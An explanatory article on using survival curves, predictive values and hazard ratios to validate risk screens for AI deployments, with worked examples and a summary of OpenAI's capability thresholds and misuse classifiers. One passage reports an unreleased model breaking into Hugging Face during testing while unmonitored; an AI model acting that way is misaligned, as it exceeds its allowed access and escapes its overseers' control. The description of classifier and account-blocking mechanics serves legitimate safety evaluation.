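# Do separated time-to-incident curves validate a risk screen for AI deployments?

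## Risk screens, incidents and survival curves

A risk screen for AI sorts models, or the customers and accounts that use them, into flagged and unflagged groups according to how dangerous they appear. Developers use such screens to decide which models need extra safeguards before release and which users to warn or cut off. One way to check a screen, borrowed from medicine, is to follow both groups over time, record when harmful events happen, and plot the share of each group that has not yet had one. Medical researchers use these plots, called survival curves, to compare patients who test positive for a marker with patients who test negative. A deployment here means the unit a study follows, which may be a model, a customer organisation, an account or a product. An incident is the harmful event that the screen is meant to predict, as the study defines and records it.

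Suppose a provider of AI models has 10,000 business customers, each with one deployment. On 1 January its screen flags 500 of them, or 5%. The provider takes no action on the flags and follows every deployment for a year. By the end of December, 40 of the 500 flagged deployments have had an incident (8%), against 60 of the 9,500 unflagged ones (about 0.6%). Both groups' survival curves start at 100%. The flagged group's curve falls to 92% while the other stays above 99%, and the provider announces that it has validated its screen.

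### What "validated" could mean

The provider may mean only that the flag is associated with incidents, and it clearly is. A screen that flagged 5% of customers at random would have caught about 5 of the 100 incidents. This one caught 40, far more than chance would explain.

"Validated" may mean that the screen separates risky deployments from safe ones well, which statisticians call discrimination. The screen's record on this is more mixed, because 60 of the 100 incidents came from customers it had passed, and 460 of the 500 flagged customers had no incident that year. Whether that is good enough probably depends on how well other screens could do on the same customers.

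Some screens also give probabilities, and validation can then mean showing that those probabilities are right, which is called calibration. If the provider had told its board in January that a flagged customer had a 30% chance of an incident within the year, the curves would look exactly as they do now, but the 30% would be nearly four times the actual rate.

Finally, the provider may mean that acting on the flag does more good than harm. If it had suspended all 500 flagged customers in January, it might have prevented up to 40 incidents, but it would also have shut out 460 customers who would have caused none. That is probably a bad trade if the incidents are spam campaigns, and probably a good one if they are serious attempts to make a pathogen. Suspension might also prevent fewer than 40 incidents, since suspended customers could open new accounts or move to a competitor. The two curves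 don't show how often either would happen, because the provider suspended nobody.

### Capability thresholds and misuse classifiers

What a study can follow depends on what the screen flags, and AI developers screen at quite different levels.

A capability threshold flags a whole model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in an area if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 could in making a known biological or chemical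 threat.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an indicative score, fixed in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. It judges all the evidence and doesn't rely on a test score alone. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

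These details come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. The levels stayed in use. In September OpenAI gave the conditions for Critical cybersecurity capability in nearly the same words as version 2. It then applied the levels to two new models in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's ratings. Both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for self-improvement.

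Every customer who uses Astra therefore uses a flagged model. A study that follows models has very few units, since a developer releases only a handful of frontier models a year. Following customers instead does not solve this, because all customers of one model share one flag. A study of ten thousand customers of a flagged model and ten thousand of an unflagged one compares only two models, which will also differ in price, release date, safeguards and the kind of people they attract.

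Survival curves are also hard to apply to this kind of screen. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the test finds. A true case here is a model that has the capability, whether or not anybody ever does harm with it, so a test could have perfect precision and recall without a single incident on record. OpenAI also notes that some of the harms it prepares for have never happened, so a study with survival curves would have to count less severe events.

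A misuse classifier assesses users' behaviour. OpenAI explains in its guidance for developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can also attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for each end user. OpenAI can then delay its answers to that user while it runs more checks or, where it is highly confident of a violation, block that identifier without blocking the rest of the organisation.

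The same suspicious questions about biology can thus get a request, a person or a company with thousands of users flagged. A study can't treat these as interchangeable. A company with ten thousand users has many more chances of an incident in a year than any one of them, so a curve for companies will normally fall faster than a curve for individuals even if nobody behaves differently. Individuals are also harder to track, because safety identifiers are optional and don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces unless the developer passes them along. A blocked person who comes back under a new account will count as two people.

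The starting date needs the same care. A model usually has its flag before release, but an account may get one mid-year. An account first flagged in June must have stayed open until then. If the study puts it in the flagged group from January, it wrongly counts five safe months toward that group, when the account had no flag. The usual remedy is to group accounts by the flags they have on one date and count from that date. Some incidents also happen before public release, the obvious starting date for a model. In one incident from Constantin's report, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. A study that counted from public release would miss it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, so a study of the monitoring system would have no flag of either kind for that incident.

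### Ten deployments, month by month

The statistical tools are easiest to learn by hand on a small sample, so the example below uses ten invented deployments. Five are flagged on the starting date of the twelve-month study, and five are not.

| Deployment | Group | Last month of follow-up | Why follow-up ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flagged | 2 | Incident |
| B | Flagged | 4 | Incident |
| C | Flagged | 7 | Customer left |
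| D | Flagged | 9 | Incident |
| E | Flagged | 12 | Study ended |
| F | Unflagged | 5 | Incident |
| G | Unflagged | 8 | Customer left |
| H | Unflagged | 10 | Incident |
| I | Unflagged | 12 | Study ended |
| J | Unflagged | 12 | Study ended |

C and G are the awkward cases. Each left before it had an incident, and nobody knows what would have happened afterwards. Statisticians call this censoring. (Strictly speaking E, I and J are censored too, but only at month 12, by which time their result for the year is known.)

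Counting C as safe leaves two of the five flagged deployments, or 40%, free of incidents at the end, but it assumes that C would have stayed safe for five months that nobody observed. Leaving C out gives one of four, or 25%, but it ignores the seven months in which C was known to be safe.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses C for as long as C was there. In each month with an incident, one takes the deployments still under follow-up, works out the share that got through the month without an incident, and multiplies the curve's previous value by that share. For the flagged group:

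| Month | Still followed | Event | Share getting through | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | A has an incident | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | B has an incident | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 3 | C leaves | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 2 | D has an incident | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 1 | Study ends | 1 | 0.30 |

The curve is S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), where the product runs over all incident times up to t, dᵢ is the number of incidents at each time and nᵢ is the number of deployments still followed just before it. C's departure does not move the curve, but it makes the next drop larger, because one incident at month 9 then removes half of the remaining group. In the unflagged group, the curve falls to 4/5 at month 5. G leaves at month 8, so three deployments remain at month 10, when an incident lowers the curve to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 0.53. The estimated share free of incidents at twelve months is therefore 30% in the flagged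 group and 53% in the unflagged group.

All this assumes that deployments that leave have the same risk as those that stay. The assumption is doubtful if C's operator left to find a provider with looser rules, and it fails when the provider closes flagged accounts.

The hazard is the rate of incidents, per unit of time, among deployments that have not yet had one. With so few deployments, it makes sense to average it over the year. The flagged group had three incidents in 34 months of follow-up (2 + 4 + 7 + 9 + 12), or 0.088 per deployment per month. The unflagged group had two in 47 months, or 0.043. The hazard ratio is the first rate divided by the second, about 2.1. Researchers more often estimate it by Cox regression, which, at each incident, compares the deployment that had it with all those still under follow-up at that moment. Here it gives about 2.4.

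A single hazard ratio assumes that the ratio stays roughly constant over time. If flagged deployments were much riskier in the first month and no riskier afterwards, one number would hide the difference between the two periods. The hazard ratio is also easy to mistake for the ratio of the shares of deployments that had an incident by the end of the year. Here the hazard ratio is 2.4, but the Kaplan-Meier estimates of those shares are 70% for flagged deployments and 47% for unflagged ones, a ratio of 1.5.

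The log-rank test checks whether a gap between two curves could easily be due to chance. It assumes that both groups have the same hazard, so the probability that an incident falls on a flagged deployment equals the flagged share of the deployments still being followed. That share is 5 in 10 at month 2, 4 in 9 at month 4, 3 in 8 at month 5, 2 in 5 at month 9 and 1 in 4 at month 10. The sum is 1.97 expected incidents in the flagged group, where three occurred. The excess of 1.03 is slightly less than one standard deviation (1.08), which gives a p-value of about 0.34. If the hazards were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would therefore occur in roughly a third of such studies. The 95% confidence interval for the Cox hazard ratio runs from about 0.4 to 15, which includes 1, the value for equal hazards.

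The test measures how strong the evidence is for some association, so even a weak screen can produce a tiny p-value if there are enough deployments. With a hundred times as many deployments in the same pattern, the p-value would drop far below one in a million, but the hazard ratio would still be about 2.4.

### The two-by-two table

To count the incidents a screen catches and misses, we have to choose a cutoff time, called the horizon. Six months is convenient here because C and G were both still under follow-up then, so the status of all ten deployments is known. At twelve months, we could not be certain where C and G belong in the table.

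| | Incident by month 6 | No incident by month 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 (A, B) | 3 (C, D, E) | 5 |
| Unflagged | 1 (F) | 4 (G, H, I, J) | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Two standard measures, sensitivity and specificity, come from the columns. Sensitivity is the share of deployments with an incident that were flagged (here 2/3), and specificity is the share of deployments without an incident that were not flagged (4/7). The rows give the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged deployments that have an incident by the horizon (2/5), and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of unflagged deployments that do not (4/5). The base rate is the share of all deployments that have an incident by the horizon (3/10). Epidemiologists call it cumulative incidence, and people debating survival curves often call it prevalence.

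All five figures depend on the horizon as much as on the screen. D counts as a false alarm at six months, but it would count as a correct flag with a horizon of nine months or longer, because it had an incident at month 9.

Bayes' rule connects the measures:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all deployments that have both a flag and an incident. The denominator adds the share that have a flag but no incident, giving the share of all deployments with a flag. For the ten deployments, the fraction is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, the same as the 2/5 in the table.

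For the provider with 10,000 customers and a one-year horizon, the base rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 40% (40 of the 100 customers with an incident) and the specificity is 95.4% (9,440 of the 9,900 customers without an incident). Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.046), or 8%. The NPV is 99.4%. The 40% and the 8% are easy to confuse because both count the same 40 customers, but the sensitivity is their share of the 100 customers who had an incident, while the PPV is their share of the 500 who were flagged.

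## Why the flagged group's curve is a predictive value

The provider's flagged curve ended the year at 92% because 460 of the 500 flagged customers had no incident. The other 40 did, so the screen's PPV was 8%, and the curve's endpoint is 100% minus the PPV. The unflagged curve ended at 99.4%, which is the NPV, the share of unflagged customers with no incident (9,440 of 9,500).

The same is true at any other horizon. Write S(t | flagged) and S(t | unflagged) for the heights of the two curves at time t. If nobody has left the study early, then

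S(t | flagged) = 1 − PPV(t)

S(t | unflagged) = NPV(t)

and the gap between the curves is

S(t | unflagged) − S(t | flagged) = PPV(t) + NPV(t) − 1.

For the provider, the gap between the curves is 0.08 + 0.994 − 1, or 7.4 percentage points. A survival plot for a screen therefore shows its NPV and one minus its PPV at each horizon. Survival curves never rise, so as the horizon gets longer, the PPV can't fall and the NPV can't rise. A provider can get a higher PPV by measuring over a longer horizon, without changing the screen.

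When some deployments leave early, simple counting no longer works, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate replaces it. For the ten invented deployments, the twelve-month curves stood at 30% and 53%, so the estimated PPV is 70% and the estimated NPV is 53%, even though the outcomes of C and G are unknown. *Quantifying and Comparing the Accuracy of Binary Biomarkers* (Moskowitz and Pepe, 2004) extended predictive values to censored data of this kind. Teschendorff and Caldas (2008) wrote the two equations in the form above in *A robust classifier of high predictive value to identify good prognosis patients*. They had built a seven-gene test for breast cancers that lack oestrogen receptors, and they cared most about the NPV because patients with a good prognosis might be able to avoid aggressive treatment.

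### Getting sensitivity and specificity back

The two curves don't give sensitivity or specificity on their own, because they don't show how many deployments are in each group. The missing piece is the flagged share, f. Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe (2000), in *Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker*, defined sensitivity and specificity at any time t, just as the two-by-two table does for a single horizon. Bayes' rule then gives

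sensitivity(t) = f × [1 − S(t | flagged)] / [1 − S(t)]

specificity(t) = (1 − f) × S(t | unflagged) / S(t)

where S(t) is the curve for all deployments together. In the first formula, the numerator is the share of all deployments that have both a flag and an incident, and the denominator is the share that have an incident. For the provider, the sensitivity is 0.05 × 0.08 / 0.01 = 0.40, and the specificity is 0.95 × 0.994 / 0.99 = 0.954, the same as in the two-by-two table.

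With censoring, the two groups' estimates don't quite average to the overall estimate. Half of the ten deployments were flagged, so the overall curve ought to end halfway between 0.30 and 0.533, at 0.417, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate for all ten is 0.42. The flagged group's estimate assumes that C would have fared like the flagged deployments that stayed, while the pooled estimate assumes it would have fared like all the deployments that stayed. The difference is trivial here, but it can matter more for a screen that produces a score, which researchers may want to assess at many cutoffs. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017) point out in their review of such methods, *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, that this estimator can make sensitivity rise as the cutoff gets stricter, which is impossible for the true sensitivity, and can even give values outside the range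 from 0 to 1. Heagerty and colleagues had noticed the problem and offered a second estimator, which uses information from people with similar scores.

These measures let us compare two tests at the same false-alarm rate. *Introduction to Development and Evaluation of Dynamic Predictions*, a set of course notes by Bansal and Heagerty, gives an example with 253 women diagnosed with breast cancer between the ages of 20 and 44. Laboratories had measured the percentage of tumour cells copying their DNA, using an older method and a newer one. With cutoffs that gave both methods a specificity of 0.71 at five years, the newer method had a sensitivity of 0.82 and the older one 0.54. It would be hard to compare the methods this exactly by looking at their survival curves.

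### Krstajic's objection

Krstajic (2016), in *Why comparing survival curves between two prognostic subgroups may be misleading*, starts from the same identity and reaches a much stronger conclusion. Krstajic claims that researchers can't estimate the survival curves of a high-risk and a low-risk group unless they know the survival rate in the population.

In a randomised trial, each patient's group is known, but a patient whom a test labels high-risk may in fact be low-risk. Krstajic therefore treats the validation of such a test as a classification problem. At a chosen time, such as five years, patients are positive if they have had the event and negative if they haven't. The high-risk group's survival rate at that time is 1 − PPV, and the low-risk group's is the NPV. Both depend on prevalence, which is one minus the population's survival rate at that time. Krstajic argues that a validation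 sample can supply sensitivity and specificity, but that prevalence must come from another source. The same reasoning applies at every time point on both curves. Krstajic adds that the hazard ratio and the log-rank p-value may also be wrong.

(The paper's text swaps two labels while setting this up. It calls high-risk patients who stay free of the event false negatives, and low-risk patients who have it false positives, when it should be the other way round. The table of simulated results has the labels right, and the calculations agree with the table.)

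Krstajic simulated 400 high-risk and 400 low-risk patients with no censoring. Within five years, 318 of the high-risk patients and 257 of the low-risk ones had the event, so the curves stood at 82/400 = 0.205 for the high-risk group and 143/400 = 0.3575 for the low-risk group. The sensitivity was 318/575, or 0.553, and the specificity was 143/225, or 0.636. This is a weak test because the two add up to only 1.19, and labelling patients at random gives a sum of 1.

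Five-year survival among all 800 patients was 28.125%. Krstajic kept sensitivity and specificity fixed and used Bayes' rule to work out where the curves would stand in populations with other survival rates:

| Five-year survival in the population | High-risk group | Low-risk group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0682 | 0.1364 | 0.0682 |
| 20% | 0.1414 | 0.2623 | 0.1209 |
| 28.125% (as simulated) | 0.2050 | 0.3575 | 0.1525 |
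| 50% | 0.3972 | 0.5871 | 0.1899 |
| 70% | 0.6059 | 0.7684 | 0.1625 |
| 90% | 0.8557 | 0.9275 | 0.0718 |

If 90% of the population survives five years, about 86% of the high-risk group survives, compared with 21% in the simulated sample. The gap between the groups is also less than half as wide as in that sample.

Krstajic also gives a formula for the gap. With π for the base rate and f for the flagged share, it comes to

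gap = π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [f(1 − f)]

where f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity). The gap is zero for a test no better than chance. For a better test it has a single peak, and it shrinks towards zero as the event becomes either very rare or nearly universal. A sample with the wrong survival rate can therefore mislead in both directions. For a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, a sample with 30% survival shows a gap of 0.169, but the gap is only 0.074 in a population with 10% survival. For a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, a sample with 10% survival shows a gap of 0.299, and in a population with 50% survival the gap is 0.476.

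Krstajic advises researchers to stop comparing the curves and to report each group's survival at stated times, calculated from sensitivity, specificity and the population's survival rate. If nobody knows that rate, researchers should report only sensitivity and specificity.

### When the base rate is already in the data

The arithmetic is right, but I don't need an outside figure for the base rate if the sample can supply one.

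If researchers follow a random sample of the population, the share of the sample that has an event estimates the population's rate, and the curves already reflect it. Krstajic's table supports this, because the row for 28.125% reproduces the Kaplan-Meier estimates exactly. Krstajic accepts that a representative sample would be enough, but doubts that validation samples are often representative.

The contrast with randomised trials is also limited. A deployment either has a flag or doesn't, just as a patient is either in the treatment arm or not, and the measured survival of flagged deployments is true of that group even if some flags were undeserved. Survival in a trial's treatment arm also depends on how ill the enrolled patients were, so doctors face the same difficulty when they apply trial results to other patients.

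In *Time-dependent Predictive Values of Prognostic Biomarkers with Failure Time Outcome*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues estimate the positive predictive value directly from the survival of people who test positive. They tried this on 1,000 patients from a heart failure trial, using the Seattle Heart Failure Model, a risk score that co-author Wayne Levy had helped develop on other patients. About 8% of all the patients died within a year, compared with 14% of the half with the highest scores and 29% of the top 5%.

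They require the cohort to be a random sample of the population in which doctors will use the test, because predictive values depend on how common the outcome is. The simple estimate also requires that people's chance of leaving the study doesn't depend on their score. In AIDS studies, for instance, follow-up may depend on patients' CD4 cell counts, which also predict survival. A provider that closed its highest-scoring accounts first would have a similar problem. The flagged accounts still open would be the lower-risk ones, so the flagged group's curve would be too high.

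Krstajic's second simulation shows how much informative censoring can distort survival estimates, although the paper doesn't present it that way. From the same 800 patients, Krstajic picked 30% of each group at random and ended each one's follow-up at a random moment before that patient's event. No event time changed, yet the five-year survival estimates rose from 0.205 to 0.2463 in the high-risk group and from 0.3575 to 0.4238 in the low-risk group. A patient whose event would come at two years could leave only during those two years, so the patients who left at any given moment were, on average, closer to their event than those who stayed. Kaplan-Meier assumes that those who leave and those who stay have the same risk, so its estimates were too optimistic.

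Sensitivity and specificity barely changed in this run (0.571 and 0.637). When Krstajic combined them with the true survival rate of 28.125%, the results were 0.199 and 0.368, close to the correct values. So when follow-up is poor, a base rate from an outside source can help even if the sample is representative.

### One screen in two samples

Krstajic's warning matters most when researchers build a sample around the incidents, or carry a result from one population to another. Take a screen with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 at one year, and a population of 100,000 deployments, of which 100 have an incident in that time. With complete follow-up, the counts are:

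| | Incident | No incident | Total | Curve at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 | 98.4% |
| Unflagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 | 99.98% |

The screen catches four incidents in five, but the curves end only 1.6 points apart and would be hard to tell apart on a plot with an axis from 0 to 100%. The PPV is 1.6%. The NPV is 99.98%, only slightly above the 99.9% that a screen would have if it flagged no deployments, because 99.9% of all deployments had no incident. Teschendorff and Caldas similarly compared their gene test's NPV with the value expected from the known proportion of good outcomes.

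Following 100,000 deployments is expensive, especially if someone has to read through logs to decide what counts as an incident. A researcher might instead take all 100 deployments with incidents and a random 100 of the others. If the screen flags the expected number in each group, the counts become:

| | Incident | No incident | Total | Curve at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5.9% |
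| Unflagged | 20 | 95 | 115 | 82.6% |

The gap is now 77 points. Someone who read the flagged curve as an absolute risk would conclude that 94% of flagged deployments go on to have an incident, when the true figure is 1.6%. (The hazard ratio also differs between the two samples, but it is larger in the full population.)

The researcher can undo the distortion if the sampling fraction is known. *Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases* (2022) gives the usual weights for a study that includes every case, which are 1 for each case and the inverse of the sampling fraction for each non-case. Here the researcher sampled 100 of 99,900 incident-free deployments, so each one represents 999. The five flagged ones represent 4,995. Adding the 80 flagged incidents gives 5,075, so the flagged curve ends at 4,995/5,075, or 98.4%. The 95 unflagged ones represent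 94,905. Adding the 20 unflagged incidents gives 94,925, so the unflagged curve ends at 94,905/94,925, or 99.98%.

The same weights correct the curve at every earlier step. Without them, the first incident in the flagged group lowers its curve by 1/85, or more than one percentage point. With them, the drop is 1/5,075, or about 0.02 points.

The same answer also follows from Bayes' rule, using the sensitivity and specificity from the enriched sample and the real base rate. A flag multiplies the odds of an incident by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.80/0.05 = 16. In the enriched sample, the odds start at 1 to 1, so among flagged deployments they are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. In the population, they start at 1 to 999 and become 16 to 999, or 1.6%.

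This second method also works for a new population, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same there, which is a substantial assumption. For the same screen, the curves would end at these levels:

| Base rate | Flagged curve | Unflagged curve | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 99.98% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 86.1% | 99.8% | 13.7 |
| 10% | 36.0% | 97.7% | 61.7 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 82.6% | 76.7 |
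| 90% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 33.9 |

The gap between the curves peaks at about 79 percentage points, when a little over a third of deployments have incidents. When incidents are rare, the gap is roughly proportional to the base rate, so a provider whose customers have incidents at a tenth of the rate in a published study can expect a gap about a tenth as wide, even if the screen works equally well in both settings.

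Weighting corrects the PPV but doesn't make it as precise as an estimate from the full cohort. The corrected PPV depends heavily on the five flagged deployments that had no incident, and another random sample of 100 incident-free deployments could easily have contained three or eight. A 95% confidence interval for 5 in 100 runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Even with the sensitivity fixed at 0.80, that gives a PPV between 0.7% and 4.7%. If the researcher treated the 5,075 weighted deployments as real observations, the usual formula would give a much narrower interval, from 1.2% to 1.9%. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* (2012) examines six ways of calculating these intervals. The simplest puts the unweighted counts into the standard formula, but the proportions in that formula then don't match the corrected PPV.

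A single weight of 999 is right only if every incident-free deployment had the same chance of selection. In a nested case-control study, researchers pick comparison subjects for each case from those still under follow-up when the case occurs. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) explains that people who survive longer are then more likely to enter the sample, because they are available for selection more often. An account open all year could serve as a comparison for any of the 100 incidents, while one that closed in February could serve only for the earliest, so the weights have to allow for this difference. If the researcher used whichever incident-free customers agreed to share their logs, the sampling fraction is unknown, and the researcher can't rely on any weight to fix the problem.

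### What the plots are good for

Krstajic was partly replying to Royston and Altman, who strongly recommend plotting survival curves for risk groups (*External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, 2013). They make the fairly modest claim that the plots are "informal evidence of discrimination", and they say that wider separation means better discrimination.

The table of base rates shows why comparing the gaps between curves is risky across two datasets. It can also mislead when two screens are applied to the same deployments. Suppose a second screen flags only 10 of the 100,000 deployments, and 5 of them have incidents. Its flagged curve ends at 50%, so its gap is about 50 points, against 1.6 for the screen above. Yet it misses 95 of the 100 incidents. It might be the better choice if each flag leads to a costly investigation, but it would be nearly useless for preventing most of the harm.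 To know how many incidents a screen catches, a reader needs the share of deployments it flags as well as the plot.

Royston and Altman warn that a naive comparison of curves between datasets could mislead, because the mix of patients may differ and people within one risk group may still vary in their prognosis. They also think two risk groups are probably too few for clinical practice and research.

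Royston and Altman reject log-rank p-values as a way of validating a model, though some analysts treat a statistically significant difference between risk groups in new data as success. Such a result rejects the hypothesis that the groups have identical survival, which Royston and Altman call "silly", and shows very little about how well the model separates patients. They consider hazard ratios a sensible check on discrimination. Bansal and Heagerty (2019), in *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods*, are more sceptical of hazard ratios, which they regard as measures of association that can be statistically significant even when a marker predicts poorly. They prefer measures that build on sensitivity and specificity.

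Royston and Altman assess calibration separately from discrimination, and their example shows why. They built a model with four risk groups from the records of 1,546 breast cancer patients in Rotterdam and tested it on 686 patients from a German trial. Discrimination held up well. The hazard ratio between the worst and best groups was 4.75 in the Dutch data and 6.33 in the German data, although the second figure was quite uncertain. Calibration was less good. The model predicted that 78% of the German patients in the second-best group would be alive without a recurrence after two years, and the observed figure was 85%. In the worst group, the prediction was 47% and the observed figure 53%.

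A check like this requires absolute predictions, and the Cox model doesn't provide them by itself. It estimates the ratio of one patient's hazard to another's, but not the baseline survival curve needed to turn those ratios into probabilities. Royston and Altman found that published models almost never include that curve. Without it, other researchers can test whether a model ranks patients correctly, but they can't strictly test whether its probabilities are right.

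## What happens to the hazard ratio when incidents are rare

The provider's flagged customers had incidents at about 13 times the rate of its other customers. A ratio like this leaves out the overall level of risk, but it doesn't entirely avoid the trouble with the curves. If a screen's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, its hazard ratio still depends on the base rate, strongly when incidents are common and hardly at all when they are rare.

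### Three ratios from the same two curves

Let p₁ be the share of flagged deployments that have an incident by the horizon (the PPV), and p₀ the same share among unflagged deployments (one minus the NPV). Three ratios compare them:

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

log-survival ratio = log(1 − p₁) / log(1 − p₀)

The log-survival ratio equals the hazard ratio when hazards are proportional, meaning that the flagged group's hazard is always the same multiple, H, of the unflagged group's. A group's survival at time t is e raised to minus its cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over all moments until t. Multiplying the hazard by H also multiplies the cumulative hazard by H, so

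S(t | flagged) = S(t | unflagged)^H

and taking logarithms gives H as the log-survival ratio. If H is 2 and 90% of unflagged deployments are still free of incidents, then 0.9², or 81%, of flagged ones are. When hazards aren't proportional, the log-survival ratio is an average of the hazard ratio over the period, with more weight on times when the unflagged group's hazard is high. Cox regression weights the times differently, so it can give a somewhat different number.

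The three ratios can differ widely. Stare and Maucort-Boulch (2016), in *Odds Ratio, Hazard Ratio and Relative Risk*, give the example of the Titanic, where 79% of the men and 27% of the women died. The men's risk of dying was about 2.9 times the women's, but their odds were about 10 times as high. The log-survival ratio for the same figures is about 5. Tsubota and Beppu (2025), in *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models*, proved that this ratio falls between the other two whenever the risk ratio is not 1.

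When risks are small, the hazard ratio, risk ratio and odds ratio are nearly equal. The quantity −log(1 − p) equals p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …, and the odds p/(1 − p) equal p + p² + p³ + …, so both are close to p when p is small. As a rule of thumb, if the curves end g percentage points apart, the hazard ratio is about g/2 percent higher than the risk ratio, and the odds ratio is about g percent higher. The provider's curves ended 7.4 points apart, with a risk ratio of 12.7, a log-survival ratio of 13.2 (about 4% higher) and an odds ratio of 13.7 (about 8% higher).

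Incidents therefore have to be rare in the flagged group, not just overall, before the three ratios can be used interchangeably. No single cutoff defines "rare". In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) compared two hypothetical cancer trials and asked when the hazard ratio would be within 2% of the risk ratio. A five-year risk of 10% was low enough for that in one trial but not in the other.

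### If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed

Substituting Bayes' rule into the odds ratio makes the base rate cancel:

odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

The diagnostic odds ratio of a screen with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 is (0.80/0.20) × (0.95/0.05) = 4 × 19 = 76, whether one deployment in a thousand has an incident or nine in ten do. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives a similar example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The odds ratio is 36 at prevalences of 1%, 50% and 99%, while kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.07, 0.70 and 0.12.

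The risk ratio does depend on the base rate, through the flagged share f:

risk ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − f) / f]

When incidents are very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so f is close to 1 − specificity and the risk ratio is close to the diagnostic odds ratio. The risk ratio approaches 1 when nearly every deployment has an incident, because f is then close to the sensitivity and the two factors cancel.

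The log-survival ratio lies between the risk ratio and the odds ratio, so it also approaches the diagnostic odds ratio as incidents become rare. As incidents become nearly universal, it approaches 1, but slowly. Both curves then end near zero, with the unflagged curve about 76 times as high as the flagged one. The difference between their logarithms therefore approaches log 76, while each logarithm keeps growing in magnitude, so their ratio approaches 1.

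For the same screen, the figures are:

| Base rate | PPV | Gap in points | Risk ratio | Implied hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.16 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| 1% | 13.9% | 13.7 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| 10% | 64.0% | 61.7 | 28.0 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 94.1% | 76.7 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 33.9 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 4.5 | 1.05 | 2.4 |

"Implied hazard ratio" here means the log-survival ratio at the horizon. If the base rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the PPV and the gap between the curves both shrink to about a tenth, but the hazard ratio barely changes, from 75.4 to 75.9. A provider that measured 75 in one population could expect nearly the same ratio in another where incidents are ten times rarer, provided the screen's error rates are the same in both.

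The hazard ratio estimate becomes less precise as incidents become rarer. Among 100,000 deployments, a base rate of 0.1% gives an expected 80 incidents in flagged deployments and 20 in unflagged ones, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 46 to 123. At 0.01%, the expected counts fall to 8 and 2, and the interval widens to about 16 to 360.

The table also explains the odd result from the enriched sample of 100 deployments with incidents and 100 without. Enrichment widened the gap between the curves from 1.6 points to 77 but cut the implied hazard ratio from 75 to 15, so the sample overstates the separation in the full population and understates the hazard ratio. The odds ratio is 76 in both samples. Stare and Maucort-Boulch show that if the number of cases is multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels in the odds ratio, because it appears in both the numerator and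 the denominator, but doesn't cancel in the risk ratio. A researcher with an enriched sample of this kind can therefore report the odds ratio, which will be close to the population's hazard ratio if incidents are rare in the population.

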